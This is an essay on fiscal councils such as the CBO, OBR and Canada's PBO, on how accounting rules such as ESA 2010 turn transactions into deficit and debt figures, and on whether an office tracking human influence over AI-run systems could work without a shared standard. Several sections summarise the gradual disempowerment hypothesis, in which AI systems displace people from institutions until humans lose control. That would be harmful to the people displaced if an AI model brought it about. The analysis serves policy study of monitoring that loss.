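# Shared accounting standards and independent scorekeeping: what fiscal councils show about monitoring human influence over AI-run systems

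## Fiscal councils, the accounts they use and the question about AI

A fiscal council is a permanent public body that assesses a government's budget plans and performance independently of party politics. It makes or checks forecasts, estimates what new laws would cost and reports whether the government is likely to meet its own targets, but ministers and legislators decide on taxes and spending. A fiscal council is therefore one kind of scorekeeper, a body that reports how an actor is doing on a measure but does not set policy.

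The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps a register of these councils. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, define a fiscal council as a permanent agency with a mandate, from statute or from the executive, to assess the government's fiscal policies, plans and performance publicly and free of partisan influence. Councils assess these against official objectives, chiefly sustainable public finances in the long run and a stable economy in the nearer term. The dataset counts 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than three times as many as at the time of the global financial crisis. To be listed, a council must also fit the OECD's principles for such institutions and be visibly active. The IMF team dropped a budget committee of Vietnam's National Assembly from the register because it resembled the country's other party committees. Because the register describes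 legal arrangements, it doesn't show how many of the 54 are independent in practice.

Alonso and colleagues list four functions, of which a council may perform one or several:

- helping to keep the forecasts behind the budget unbiased
- helping to apply fiscal rules, which are standing limits on things like the deficit or debt
- costing new policies
- identifying sensible policy options, in some countries with recommendations attached

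Staff numbers run from three to more than 200.

Three councils come up most often in this report. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have an alternative to the executive branch's figures. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the agency publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year and makes no policy recommendations. It measures the cost of a bill against a baseline, which is a projection of what would happen without a new law. The estimates are advisory. The Budget Committees of the House and Senate decide whether a bill breaks the budget rules, and in Washington the word "scorekeeper" often refers to them. CBO also tallies federal revenue and spending every month, and many headlines about the deficit come from these tallies. *Federal budget deficit reaches $2T in first 11 months of fiscal year* (Revell,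 2026), for example, reports a CBO figure.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) dates from 2010. Before that, the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, produced its own forecasts and the chancellor approved them. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, they were consistently too optimistic. The OBR now forecasts the economy and the public finances five years ahead, twice a year, and scrutinises the government's estimates of what its measures will cost. It also assesses whether the government has a better than 50 per cent chance of meeting its fiscal targets under current policy. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that a recent change in the law reduced these assessments from two a year to one.

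Canada's Parliament created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006, and the office has a staff of about 40. It estimates the cost of proposals for members of either house. Before a general election, it also does this for the campaign promises of any party that asks, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*. These estimates imply no view of a policy's merits. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) likewise may not comment on whether a government policy is a good one or examine alternatives to it.

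### Deficit, debt and the ratio to GDP

The deficit is the amount by which government spending exceeds revenue in a period, under stated definitions of both. Economists call it a flow because it is measured over time. Debt is a stock, the amount a government owes on a given date, under stated definitions of "government" and of what counts as owing.

France in 2025 shows the difference between deficit and debt. The French government ran a deficit of €151.6 billion that year and owed €3,460 billion at the end of it, according to *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026), a release from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. French debt rose by €154.0 billion during the year, close to the size of the deficit, as expected when a government borrows to cover its shortfall. The two amounts can also differ widely, as in Bulgaria, where debt rose by €9.8 billion in the same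 year on a deficit of €4.7 billion. Governments can also borrow to buy shares or hold more cash, among other things, which raises debt without widening the deficit.

Sums in euros mean little unless the reader knows the size of the economy, so statisticians divide the deficit and the debt by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. French GDP was €2,991 billion in 2025, which gives a deficit of 5.1% of GDP and debt of 115.7%. EU rules set reference values of 3% for the deficit and 60% for debt. A country's debt ratio can fall even when its debt rises. Spain's debt grew by about €78 billion in 2025, but its debt ratio fell from 101.4% to 100.5% because its GDP grew faster than its debt.

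The phrase "under a stated definition" matters because official measures of debt differ. At the end of February 2026, the UK's debt was 93.1% of GDP by one Office for National Statistics (ONS) measure and 82.5% by another. The higher figure, public sector net debt, subtracts only liquid assets from what the public sector owes. The lower one, public sector net financial liabilities, includes a wider range of financial assets and liabilities. Both are correct, so anyone arguing about whether British debt is too high has to choose a measure first, and the OBR has no authority to make that choice.

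### Four separate jobs

Several bodies work on a deficit figure before a fiscal council comments on it, and the council does only one of the jobs involved.

A standard-setter writes and revises the shared standard, a written set of definitions and recording rules that both the scorekeeper and those it judges accept as determining what is counted. For most countries, the underlying standard is the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the IMF, the OECD, the United Nations, the World Bank and the European Commission publish together. It governs national accounts, the linked tables that record a country's production, income, spending, assets and debts. The EU has its own legally binding version, ESA 2010, which the UK still uses to compile its accounts. These rules also determine which organisations belong to government.

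A compiler, usually a statistical office, applies the standard to produce the figures. This takes judgement. The UK government bases its fiscal targets on national accounts concepts, so a technical ruling can move it closer to a target or further away. ONS makes these rulings, and under ESA 2010 it may not consider their political or commercial significance.

In December 2013 the ONS decided that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, was part of central government under ESA 2010. The decision put about £30 billion of the company's net debt on the government's balance sheet, according to the UK government's *Written statement to Parliament* (2013). The OBR had already noted that the change would probably add about 2% of GDP to public sector net debt. The change involved no new borrowing. The government accepted the decision as an independent statistical one. The Office for Statistics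 Regulation (2024), the UK's statistics watchdog, later reviewed the classification process and found it robust and free of outside influence.

Auditors do different work from fiscal councils, though people often confuse the two. Auditors check whether the accounts of particular public bodies are accurate and whether the money went where it was supposed to go. They mostly examine past spending, whereas much of a fiscal council's work concerns future spending. According to Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO), the country's Auditor General investigates how the government has spent its money and run its programmes, while the PBO analyses the nation's finances and estimates what proposals would cost.

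The fiscal council's own job is to judge policy, in the narrow sense of comparing a plan or result with a target or estimating the cost of a proposal. Choosing the target is a political decision. Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the Treasury sets the targets and chooses the debt measure they apply to, currently the one that gave 82.5% in February. The OBR has full discretion over its methods and forecasts. The government uses those forecasts as the official ones for its budget and must explain any disagreement with them to Parliament.

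| Job | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The five bodies behind the SNA; the EU for ESA 2010 | The EU, through ESA 2010; Eurostat for detailed methods | Congress, by statute; its Budget Committees, in consultation with CBO |
| Compiling the figures | ONS | National statistical offices and their partners; Eurostat checks and publishes | Treasury Department for budget totals |
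| Auditing the accounts | National Audit Office | Auditors of public bodies in each member state | Government Accountability Office |
| Judging policy | OBR | European Commission and Council; national fiscal councils at home | CBO estimates; the Budget Committees enforce |

The separation is cleanest in the UK. In the EU, Eurostat works on both the standard and the figures. According to its *Excessive deficit procedure*, it is solely responsible within the Commission for the methods behind the deficit and debt data, and it also assesses the figures that member states report twice a year. In October 2026 it published Bulgaria's figures with a reservation, because it was still discussing with the Bulgarian authorities how to record some operations of the country's road agency. Bulgaria had reported a 2025 deficit of 4.0% of GDP, and the disputed amounts made up 0.6 percentage points of it.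 That is a significant amount, but the disagreement was only about how existing rules applied to one agency's transactions, not about how to define a deficit.

These roles overlap more in the United States. Congress commissions CBO's estimates, passes the bills that CBO prices and writes many of the rules for pricing them. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 contains some of the rules for the baseline. CBO developed others in consultation with the Budget Committees, so it has helped write part of the standard it works under. But neither CBO nor a bill's sponsor can change the standard alone when a result is unwelcome.

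### Human influence as something to keep score of

Some AI researchers want to monitor a very different quantity, human influence over society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that people could lose this influence step by step as AI replaces them in society's institutions, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. AI could remove that dependence on people. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content and productive than one funded by its citizens' taxes. The change might be hard to see from inside, because elections could go on and GDP could rise while politicians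 relied on AI systems for what to legislate and how to draft it. Kulveit and colleagues want human influence tracked because they think a society has to detect and quantify the loss before it can respond well. They support their hypothesis with argument and historical parallels and do not offer a measured decline. They also concede that measurement will be difficult, partly because many of the systems lack any external reference point.

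Suppose a government created a permanent, non-partisan office to report every year on human influence over AI-run systems. Human influence here means the degree to which people shape what a system does. An AI-run system is an economic, political or cultural institution in which AI systems make or prepare many of the decisions. The office could copy the OBR's duty to publish, its freedom over methods and its ban on commenting on the merits of policy, but not its definitions. A British minister can attack a debt forecast, but the Charter has already named the measure of debt and ONS has already decided whose borrowing counts. Nobody has settled the equivalent points for human influence. If a legislature passes, unamended, a bill that an AI system proposed and drafted, one person will say that the legislators were in charge because they could have voted no, and another will say that they had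 stopped shaping the law. The two can agree on every fact about how the bill passed and still want the office to report different numbers. Could the office do its job without definitions already set by someone else, as a fiscal council's are?

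## How accounting rules turn a year's transactions into a deficit

Suppose that an invented country's government does the following in one year, with all amounts in billions:

- collects 400 in taxes
- spends 390 on wages, benefits and other running costs
- builds a bridge for 30
- lends 20 to students
- sells shares in a company for 15

The state railway, a separate company that the government owns, also borrows 25 to cover its loss. Even if everyone accepts these amounts, they don't yet add up to a deficit. Under the usual national accounts rules the deficit is 20, but changing one rule at a time gives quite different answers:

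| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts, railway outside government | 390 + 30 − 400 | Deficit of 20 |
| Loans and share sales also count | 20 + 20 − 15 | Deficit of 25 |
| Railway inside government | 20 + 25 | Deficit of 45 |
| 40 per cent of the student loans count as a gift | 20 + 8 | Deficit of 28 |
| Bridge left out | 390 − 400 | Surplus of 10 |

### Which bodies belong to government

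The railway makes the largest difference. Under the EU's rules, ESA 2010, its borrowing adds to the deficit only if it belongs to "general government". Eurostat's *Manual on Government Deficit and Debt* (2023), which explains how to apply ESA 2010, sets out the conditions. The railway must be able to make its own decisions and keep its own accounts, the government must control it, and it must not be a market producer, which is roughly a body that funds itself through sales. If a body can't make its own decisions, statisticians add its accounts to those of whoever controls it. So a government usually can't move borrowing off its books just by setting up a shell company.

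Control means the ability to determine a body's general policy. Any one of three powers is enough: appointing or removing most of the board, doing the same for the committees that take the key decisions, or holding a majority of the votes. Votes held through other companies count too. In an example from the manual, a government holds 30 per cent of a company directly. A public corporation that is 75 per cent government-owned holds another 40 per cent, and a private firm that is 10 per cent government-owned holds the rest. The government's direct and indirect stakes add up to 63 per cent of the company, but it controls 70 per cent of the votes, because it commands all of the public corporation's votes and none of the private firm's.

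Where a government has none of these powers, statisticians weigh weaker evidence, such as contracts, limits on borrowing and unusually tight regulation. In July 2020 ONS reclassified British train operators with emergency pandemic contracts as part of the public sector. The contracts had transferred almost all revenue and cost risk to the UK and Scottish governments, and the companies needed government agreement to make substantial changes to fares or staffing. Ordinary regulation is not enough to make a company public, so statisticians still classify most British utility suppliers as private, although regulators control their prices and set service standards.

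Under the accounting rules, a government that has the power to control a company counts as controlling it, even if it never intervenes. Nobody has settled whether a legislature that passes AI-drafted bills unamended is likewise in control because it could reject them. Counting unused powers as control works well enough for allocating debts. Applied to human influence, it could hide the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, since people might keep powers that they had stopped using.

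For the last condition, statisticians compare the railway's sales with its production costs, which include wages, materials, depreciation and net interest. If sales cover more than half of costs over several years, the railway is normally a public corporation, outside general government. Statisticians first check who the customers are, though, because a company that sells only to government and faces no real competition normally belongs inside government, however much of its costs its sales cover.

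If the invented railway costs 60 to run and earns 35 from tickets, sales cover 58 per cent of its costs, so it stays outside government and the deficit stays at 20. A smaller railway with costs of 45 and ticket sales of 20 would make the same loss of 25, but its sales would cover only 44 per cent of its costs. If that continued, its borrowing would count towards the deficit, which would be 45. Statisticians wait at most three years before moving such a company into government, and they act at once if its sales look unlikely to recover.

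In this test, a subsidy counts as sales if it is paid per ticket and open to any operator, but not if it is a lump sum to cover the year's loss. If the government paid the smaller railway 5 in per-ticket subsidies, the railway's sales would rise to 25, or 56 per cent of costs, and it would be counted outside government again. The deficit would then be 25 instead of 45, even though the government had spent 5 more.

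The UK avoids part of this problem. Its headline figures cover the whole public sector, which is general government plus public corporations, so the railway's borrowing would count on either side of the 50 per cent line. ONS still has to decide which companies the government controls.

### Which transactions count

Leaving the railway aside, the government in the example took in 415 and paid out 440, so it had to borrow 25. The national accounts deficit is only 20 because statisticians leave out financial transactions, in which a government exchanges one financial asset for another or repays a debt. When the government lends 20 to students, it has 20 less in cash and 20 more in claims on them. When it sells shares for 15, it gains 15 in cash and loses shares of the same value. Neither transaction makes it richer or poorer on paper. The rule also stops ministers from reducing the deficit by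 selling shares. If those sales counted as revenue and loans were still left out, the deficit would fall from 20 to 5.

A loan is a fair exchange only if the borrower repays it. If the government expects never to recover 40 per cent of the student lending, 8 of the 20 looks more like a grant, and recording it as spending gives a deficit of 28. The ONS has split UK student loans this way since 2019. It similarly distinguishes between UK contributions to multilateral development banks. Contributions to funds that make conventional loans count as buying an asset, while those to funds that mostly give grants and very cheap loans to poor countries count as spending.

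The bridge is not a financial asset, so its full cost counts toward the deficit when the government builds it, even though people will use it for decades. Some governments therefore also watch the current balance, which leaves out investment. In the example, this is a surplus of 10, ignoring wear and tear on what the government already owns. Both balances come from the same accounts, so a finance minister who prefers the surplus of 10 as a target doesn't have to dispute the measurement of the deficit of 20.

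### When a transaction counts

Everything in the example happened within one year, but in practice payment often comes the year after the transaction. Suppose taxpayers pay 10 of the 400 in the following January. On a cash basis, the government would have collected 390, and the deficit would be 30. The national accounts use the accrual basis, under which statisticians record a transaction when the economic event takes place, whether or not money has moved. The deficit therefore stays at 20. For the same reason, a government can't reduce its deficit by paying suppliers a few weeks late.

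Accrual requires somebody to decide when the event took place, which is not always obvious. For a welfare benefit, ONS lists several possible dates: when a person applies, when officials process the application, when the money becomes payable and when the payment clears. Emission permits raise a similar problem because businesses buy them at auction and surrender them later to cover their emissions. Under the rules, the government's revenue counts from the date of surrender, which can be long after the cash arrived.

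Mistaken payments of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, are harder still. Suppose officials overpay 5, expect to recover 3 and have recovered 1 so far. ONS describes three options, which amount to deducting 5, 3 or 1 from spending, so the deficit could differ by as much as 4. ONS planned to start reviewing cases like this in 2026 and to make any changes from 2027.

### How to value what the government owes

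Measuring debt requires further rules. In the example the government borrows 25, so its gross debt rises by 25 although its deficit is 20. The EU measure covers currency and deposits, debt securities such as bonds, and loans, but not unpaid bills to suppliers or pension promises. Statisticians cancel out whatever one part of government owes another and count the rest at face value, the amount the government has to repay. If a bond with a face value of 100 trades at 80 because interest rates have risen, it still counts as 100 of debt. The measure does not subtract the government's assets.

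Public sector net financial liabilities, the measure behind the UK's debt target, subtracts financial assets. The government in the example owes 25 more than a year earlier, holds 20 more in student loans and has 15 less in shares, so its net financial liabilities rise by 20. If it expects to get back only 12 of that 20 in loans, they rise by 28. These increases equal the two deficits in the table because, in linked accounts, a government that spends more than it receives must either owe more or own less, by exactly that amount. Compilers use this link to check their work, and EU countries must show Eurostat how their deficit and other factors explain the change in their debt.

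Net financial liabilities can also move without any transaction when prices or assumptions change. A new forecast of the labour market, for example, can change the value of student loans. In June 2026 the ONS expected new valuations of public sector pension funds to lower net financial liabilities by about £25 billion for the year to March 2020. The same update would change public sector net debt, the narrower measure, by no more than £1 billion. Gross debt at face value depends on far fewer estimates, but it rises by the same amount whether a government borrows to buy sound assets or to pay wages.

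### How the SNA, the IMF manual and ESA 2010 fit together

The definitions start with the SNA, which covers households and companies as well as governments. The IMF (2025) calls it an umbrella framework for all other macroeconomic statistics. The IMF's *Government Finance Statistics Manual*, last revised in 2014, is aligned with the 2008 SNA and applies its concepts to government revenue, spending, assets and debts. ESA 2010 also derives from the 2008 SNA. Eurostat's manual, which runs to more than 470 pages, explains how to apply ESA 2010 to particular operations such as bank rescues and public-private partnerships.

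Under the 2008 SNA, a body with separate legal status generally counts as a unit in its own right. ESA 2010 also requires the body to have genuine freedom to make decisions, and Eurostat acknowledges that this difference may be material.

Governments also publish financial accounts under standards much like those for companies, but fiscal targets use statistical figures instead. Moskalenko (2026), in *Financial reporting and fiscal statistics*, a presentation from ONS, gives two main reasons. Statisticians record the economic substance of a deal rather than its legal form, and their figures are consistent with GDP, so they can be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of it. Moskalenko adds that modern accounting standards are just as good at exposing misleading arrangements, but that many countries still keep their accounts on a cash basis. Unlike financial accounts, however, the statistics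 weren't designed to hold individual public bodies to account. ONS still relies on financial accounts where it can't get more detailed data, and has to adjust them to the statistical definitions.

### Who rules on hard cases

Governments keep inventing arrangements that no manual describes. In the EU, a member state can ask Eurostat how to record a past or planned operation, and Eurostat has published all its letters of advice since 2016. For especially complex cases or general guidance, Eurostat issues formal decisions after expert groups have examined the matter. The latest decision dates from 2020, according to the European Commission's *Reporting to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which reviews the deficit and debt figures countries submitted in 2025. Eurostat also consults the Committee on Monetary, Financial and Balance of Payments Statistics, which brings together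 statisticians from national offices and central banks.

If Eurostat doubts a country's figures, it can publish them with a reservation, as it did with Bulgaria's, and if it has evidence that they break the rules, it can amend them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, described these powers in a 2011 decision. Mostly, though, Eurostat sends countries questions about their figures. In October 2025 it sent two rounds of questions to all 27 member states, a third to ten countries, a fourth to six and a fifth to four. It amended no country's figures that year. It also withdrew an October 2024 reservation about when Estonia should record some military spending, after Estonian statisticians had assigned the spending to 2023.

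In the UK, only ONS can decide which sector an organisation or transaction belongs to. A committee of its statisticians makes the decisions, sometimes with advice from outside experts. ONS publishes new decisions every month with a summary of its reasons. Government departments can submit a proposed policy for assessment, but ONS won't advise them on how to get a particular result.

Governments often have a reason to want an organisation's classification changed. Organisations that ONS places in central government come under pay controls and the Treasury's rules on managing public money, as the Office for Statistics Regulation notes. Their debts also count towards the fiscal targets. OBR's *Classification changes* cites housing associations, which provide social housing in England. They were moved into the public sector after the government acquired significant controls over them, and the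 government then legislated just enough to have them moved out again. In the OBR's view, neither move fundamentally changed the sustainability of the public finances.

The OBR can point this out, but it doesn't use its own classification. It tries to forecast the public finances as the ONS will measure them, including decisions that the ONS has announced but not yet put into its figures. If the OBR used its own, a minister who missed a target could blame the OBR's definitions.

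### How the standards change

The United Nations published the first SNA in 1953, and major revisions followed in 1968, 1993 and 2008. Work on the next revision officially began in March 2020, together with a revision of the manual for the balance of payments, which records a country's transactions with the rest of the world. The IMF reports that ten task teams shared the research for the two manuals. The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Consolidated List of Recommendations* listed the agreed changes for a global consultation.

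Statisticians then commented on the draft chapters. The introduction alone drew 54 comments from 22 respondents, but no substantive issues (Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, 2024). The working group consists of the five organisations behind the SNA. National experts could also study the drafts, and the UK National Statistician's Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics had the chapter on general government on its agenda in January 2025 (*SNA Chapters*, 2025).

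The UN Statistical Commission endorsed the 2025 SNA in March 2025. The new edition covers developments such as globalisation and digitalisation, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). For example, it now treats data as an asset and AI as a type of software.

Endorsement alone didn't change any country's deficit. *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7* (Harper and Bese Goksu, 2025) sets 2029–2030 as the target for countries to adopt the new rules. The EU will revise the ESA, and its members will probably start publishing figures on the new basis in 2029. The IMF aims to finish its new government finance manual by the end of 2027. Minutes of the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts describe the 2029–2030 dates as guidelines only, and delays seem likely because some countries have yet to adopt the 2008 SNA.

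Even if the schedule holds, the first EU figures under the new rules will arrive about nine years after the revision began. Until a country switches, its fiscal council will keep judging the government by the older definitions. Harper and Bese Goksu also want countries to recalculate earlier years when they switch, because otherwise a change in the rules could look like a change in the public finances.

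## The argument that independent scorekeeping needs a shared standard

Fiscal councils can keep working while their definitions are years out of date, because the governments they judge use the same definitions. An office that reported on human influence would have no shared definitions, old or new. This contrast suggests an argument that the office could not do its job:

1. A scorekeeper's verdict has authority only if those it judges cannot easily dispute what it is counting.
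2. Fiscal councils meet this condition because they use a standard that neither they nor the government of the day wrote.
3. Human influence has no such standard.
4. Nobody can expect one soon, because the disagreement is about values.
5. Without a shared standard, a monitor cannot function.

If premises 3, 4 and 5 are true, a government that opened such an office now would be wasting its money. Premises 1 and 2 support premise 5 but don't prove it, because even if fiscal councils did earn their authority this way, there may be other ways to earn it.

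### How a fixed definition narrows a dispute

Suppose the finance minister of the invented country has promised to keep next year's deficit below 25. She expects taxes to bring in 400, for a deficit of 20. Her opponent expects only 390, for a deficit of 30. Both count the state railway as outside government, so they disagree only about tax revenue. When the year is over, the statistical office publishes the revenue figure and everyone can see who was right.

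Now suppose that the country has no agreed definition of the deficit and that the year goes exactly as the minister expected. She leaves out the railway, counts a deficit of 20 and says she kept her promise. Her opponent adds the railway's borrowing of 25, counts 45 and says she broke it. They agree about every transaction, so no later figure can settle the dispute, and a scorekeeper that reports either 20 or 45 as the deficit has taken a side.

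Britain's fiscal council, the OBR, separates the two kinds of dispute. When it checks its old forecasts each year, as Parliament requires, it divides the gap between forecast and outcome into changes in how the ONS records the data, later changes in policy, unexpected economic developments and other factors, so a new definition isn't mistaken for a forecasting error. After the government cancelled a Budget, the OBR also decided to update its last forecast for the ONS's latest classification changes. It explained in *Restated March forecasts* that these changes mattered for public understanding of the baseline.

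A shared definition still leaves the scorekeeper with judgements to make. For its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR took the outcomes from ONS data but had to decide which of its 2020 projections to test. It chose a scenario from July 2020 over the official March forecast, which it had made before the scale of the pandemic was clear. Later data can't confirm every estimate, either. Once a law passes, nobody can observe the baseline that CBO used to estimate its cost, so two parties with identical definitions could argue about that cost indefinitely. Premise 1 allows for this because it concerns what the scorekeeper counts, not how well the scorekeeper estimates it.

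### The dependence in official texts

EU ministers came close to premise 5 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2011/85/EU* (2011), which sets requirements for how member states plan and monitor their budgets. In a recital, an introductory paragraph giving reasons for the law, they called complete and reliable public accounting "a precondition for the production of high-quality statistics" that are comparable across countries. This is a claim about bookkeeping, that a statistical office can't compile a good deficit figure if ministries and town halls keep poor records. It doesn't establish whether a fiscal council can work without the figure, or without an agreed definition of it.

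Other parts of the Directive are more relevant to scorekeeping. Ministers described ESA data as crucial to the EU's fiscal surveillance and adopted definitions of "government", "deficit" and "investment" from the ESA. They also required most countries' fiscal rules to specify what the target covers and how independent bodies will monitor it. European law therefore provides for definitions and monitoring together, but ministers did not claim that monitoring would fail without the definitions.

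Ministers repeated the sentence about accounting in the *Council Directive amending Directive 2011/85/EU* (2024). The articles of the same law, *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265* (2024), require every member state to have an independent fiscal institution that takes no instructions, can speak publicly, has stable resources and access to information, and is regularly evaluated by outsiders. A government must follow the institution's assessments or explain publicly within two months why it hasn't. These requirements don't include agreed definitions, but the rest of the law already provides them.

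The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* also leave out accounting standards. The 22 principles call only non-partisanship and independence prerequisites. This omission is weak evidence against premise 5, since the OECD was writing mainly for countries that already compile national accounts. The OECD expects councils to build credibility by publishing their data and methods in full, and a monitor of human influence could do that without waiting for an agreed definition.

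The IMF's Fiscal Transparency Code covers both standards and independent scrutiny. The FSB (2019), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, describes it as the global standard for disclosing information about public finances. Four of its principles matter here, as the IMF's *Update on the Fiscal Transparency Initiative* (2014) sets them out:

- Statisticians should compile and publish fiscal statistics in accordance with international standards.
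- Governments should present forecasts, budgets and fiscal reports on a comparable basis and explain any deviations.
- Fiscal reports should reconcile alternative measures, for example by showing how the deficit relates to the change in debt.
- Somebody independent should evaluate the government's forecasts and performance.

The principle on comparability comes closest to the mechanism behind premise 1, because nobody can check a forecast against an outcome that uses different definitions. But the IMF doesn't insist on one definition. The glossary to the IMF's *The Fiscal Transparency Code* lists two editions each of the SNA, the ESA and the IMF's own manual among the "international standards". The IMF also grades countries on each principle separately, as basic, good or advanced, so a country could do well on independent evaluation and badly on statistical standards. At the advanced grade,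 a professionally independent body compiles the statistics, and an independent entity judges the government's performance against its objectives.

The OECD and the IMF treat good figures as valuable, and the EU treats them as crucial. None of them claims that a fiscal council would be impossible without a shared standard.

### Four meanings of "settled"

Calling a definition "settled" can mean that somebody has written it down, that the parties accept it, that a third body maintains it, or that it is correct. The argument about human influence is much stronger under some of these meanings than under others.

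Nobody seems to have defined human influence precisely enough to measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence "under the chosen assessment", so two assessors could give the same country different scores. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, but an office would first need rules for what counts as "major" and "primarily". Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for more exploratory research to produce a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

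On this reading, premise 3 is true, but a competent committee could make it false within a year. Still, a written standard alone wouldn't achieve much. When the IMF tested its new Code in eight countries, it found that Ireland's consolidated fiscal reports left out public sector spending worth 12% of GDP.

Acceptance is harder to get, but the United States shows one way to get it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), CBO and the House and Senate Budget Committees all measure whether legislation complies with the budget laws. Under OMB's *Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025), they can't change a guideline or reclassify an existing account unless all four agree. They have also agreed on how to treat attempts to get around the rules. For example, if a new law relabels spending after a budget agreement, they generally ignore the new label when they enforce that agreement.

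This is a problem for premise 2 as it stands, because both the scorekeeper and the government of the day help set these rules. The rules are protected because each of the four can veto changes the others want. A more accurate premise would be that fiscal councils use a standard that no party can change alone.

Accepting a standard for human influence would mean, for example, that a government, its critics and the companies that supply its AI systems all agreed to let an office judge them by one rule, even if they didn't think it was the best one. American parties have an extra reason to accept neutral rules, because each expects to be in opposition again. An AI company and its critics don't take turns in power, so agreement might be harder to reach and keep.

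Britain relies more on a third body, because the OBR follows ONS's classifications. ONS in turn has looked to Eurostat for guidance. In November 2015, for example, it was waiting for Eurostat's advice on some environmental levies that the OBR had already included in its forecast, according to the OBR's *Anticipating the implementation of ONS classification decisions* (2015).

Premise 2 also needs qualifying because the government can choose the debt measure for its target. But HM Treasury's Charter requires the OBR to comment on several other measures at every medium-term forecast, including net debt, gross debt and net worth, so the OBR publishes the less flattering figures too.

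If "settled" means maintained by a third body, premise 4 looks much weaker. A standard-setter needs a mandate, some expertise and a procedure for ruling on hard cases, and people who disagree about values can still give it all three. It is less certain that they would then respect its rulings.

Finally, a definition might be settled in the sense that it correctly captures what people care about. Debt isn't settled in this sense, since nobody has shown which of Britain's official measures is the right one. Andy King, a former member of the committee that runs the OBR, pointed out in evidence to the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's inquiry *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) that the government could meet its debt target while debt rose for ever. The OBR reports on the target anyway. If a scorekeeper needed correct definitions, fiscal councils couldn't function either.

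The argument fails if "settled" changes meaning partway through. Deficits are settled because outside bodies maintain the definitions and the parties mostly accept them. The case for premise 4, however, tends to be about whether a definition is correct. For example, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, assessing a loss of influence involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. That is plausible, but it shows only that people may never agree on the correct definition, and they haven't agreed on one for debt either. A defender of the argument has to show that disagreement about values would also stop people from accepting a working definition or letting someone maintain one.

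### Three meanings of "precondition"

Premise 5 is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that a monitor can't exist without a shared standard, it is false, because a legislature could create an office to monitor human influence, staff it and require an annual report before any such standard existed.

The more serious claim is that nobody would believe the office. As the OECD notes, fiscal councils influence policy by persuasion and can't impose penalties. A council that governments, journalists and voters ignored would have no other way to influence policy, so a scorekeeper without credibility can hardly function. On this reading, premise 5 follows fairly directly from premise 1. The strength of the claim also depends on who has to believe the office. A minister who dislikes a verdict may reject it whatever definition is used, but the office could still be useful if legislators and the public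 trusted it.

The mildest version of premise 5 is that a monitor works worse without a shared standard. Two former OBR officials addressed a similar question at the Lords Economic Affairs Committee, about whether fiscal councils need fiscal rules. Robert Chote, who chaired the OBR, thought a council would be valuable even without rules to monitor, mainly because it makes the public finances more transparent. King said the evidence was that councils tend to work better alongside rules. Neither was discussing a council without agreed definitions, so their testimony doesn't show how well one would work. But a monitor of human influence might likewise be useful for making facts public, even if it could never report that influence had fallen below a target. If premise 5 means only this, the argument no longer shows that the office would be a waste of money, only that it would be less effective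 than a fiscal council.

### What would count against each premise

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Authority requires an undisputed count | People act on a scorekeeper's verdicts while still disputing its definitions |
| 2. Councils rely on a standard written by others | A council is trusted although it or the government wrote the rules, or distrusted although neither did |
| 3. Human influence has no standard | A government and its critics already use the same written definition |
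| 4. Disagreement about values rules one out soon | People with opposed values adopt a working definition of something equally contested |
| 5. A monitor cannot function without one | A monitor changes decisions although nobody has settled what it measures |

The cases that test these premises include the American budget reform of the 1960s, Greece's misreported deficits, the US Senate's choice of baseline in 2025, and the indices that rate countries on democracy. Under premise 1, undisputed counting is necessary for authority but may not be sufficient, so a government that breaks an agreed standard can't refute the premise. A single monitor that people trusted without an agreed definition would be much stronger evidence against it.

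## How the United States settled on one definition of the deficit

Until 1968 the United States had no single deficit for a scorekeeper to report. The federal government published three official budget totals, and politicians, economists and journalists chose among them. When President Lyndon Johnson presented his budget for fiscal 1968, which ran from July 1967 to June 1968, some newspapers led with planned spending of $135 billion, while others used $169 billion or $172 billion. The projected deficit was $8.1 billion in the administrative budget, $4.3 billion in the consolidated cash budget and $2.1 billion in the national income accounts.

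### Three totals from one set of transactions

Trust funds made the biggest difference. These are accounts for money that the law earmarks for a purpose, such as Social Security pensions or unemployment insurance. The consolidated cash budget and the national income accounts included them, but the administrative budget left them out, on the theory that the government was holding the money for others. Under the administrative budget, a president could propose a large increase in Social Security benefits without changing the deficit.

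The administrative and cash budgets counted federal loans as spending and deducted repayments. The national income accounts left loans out, as today's international rules normally do.

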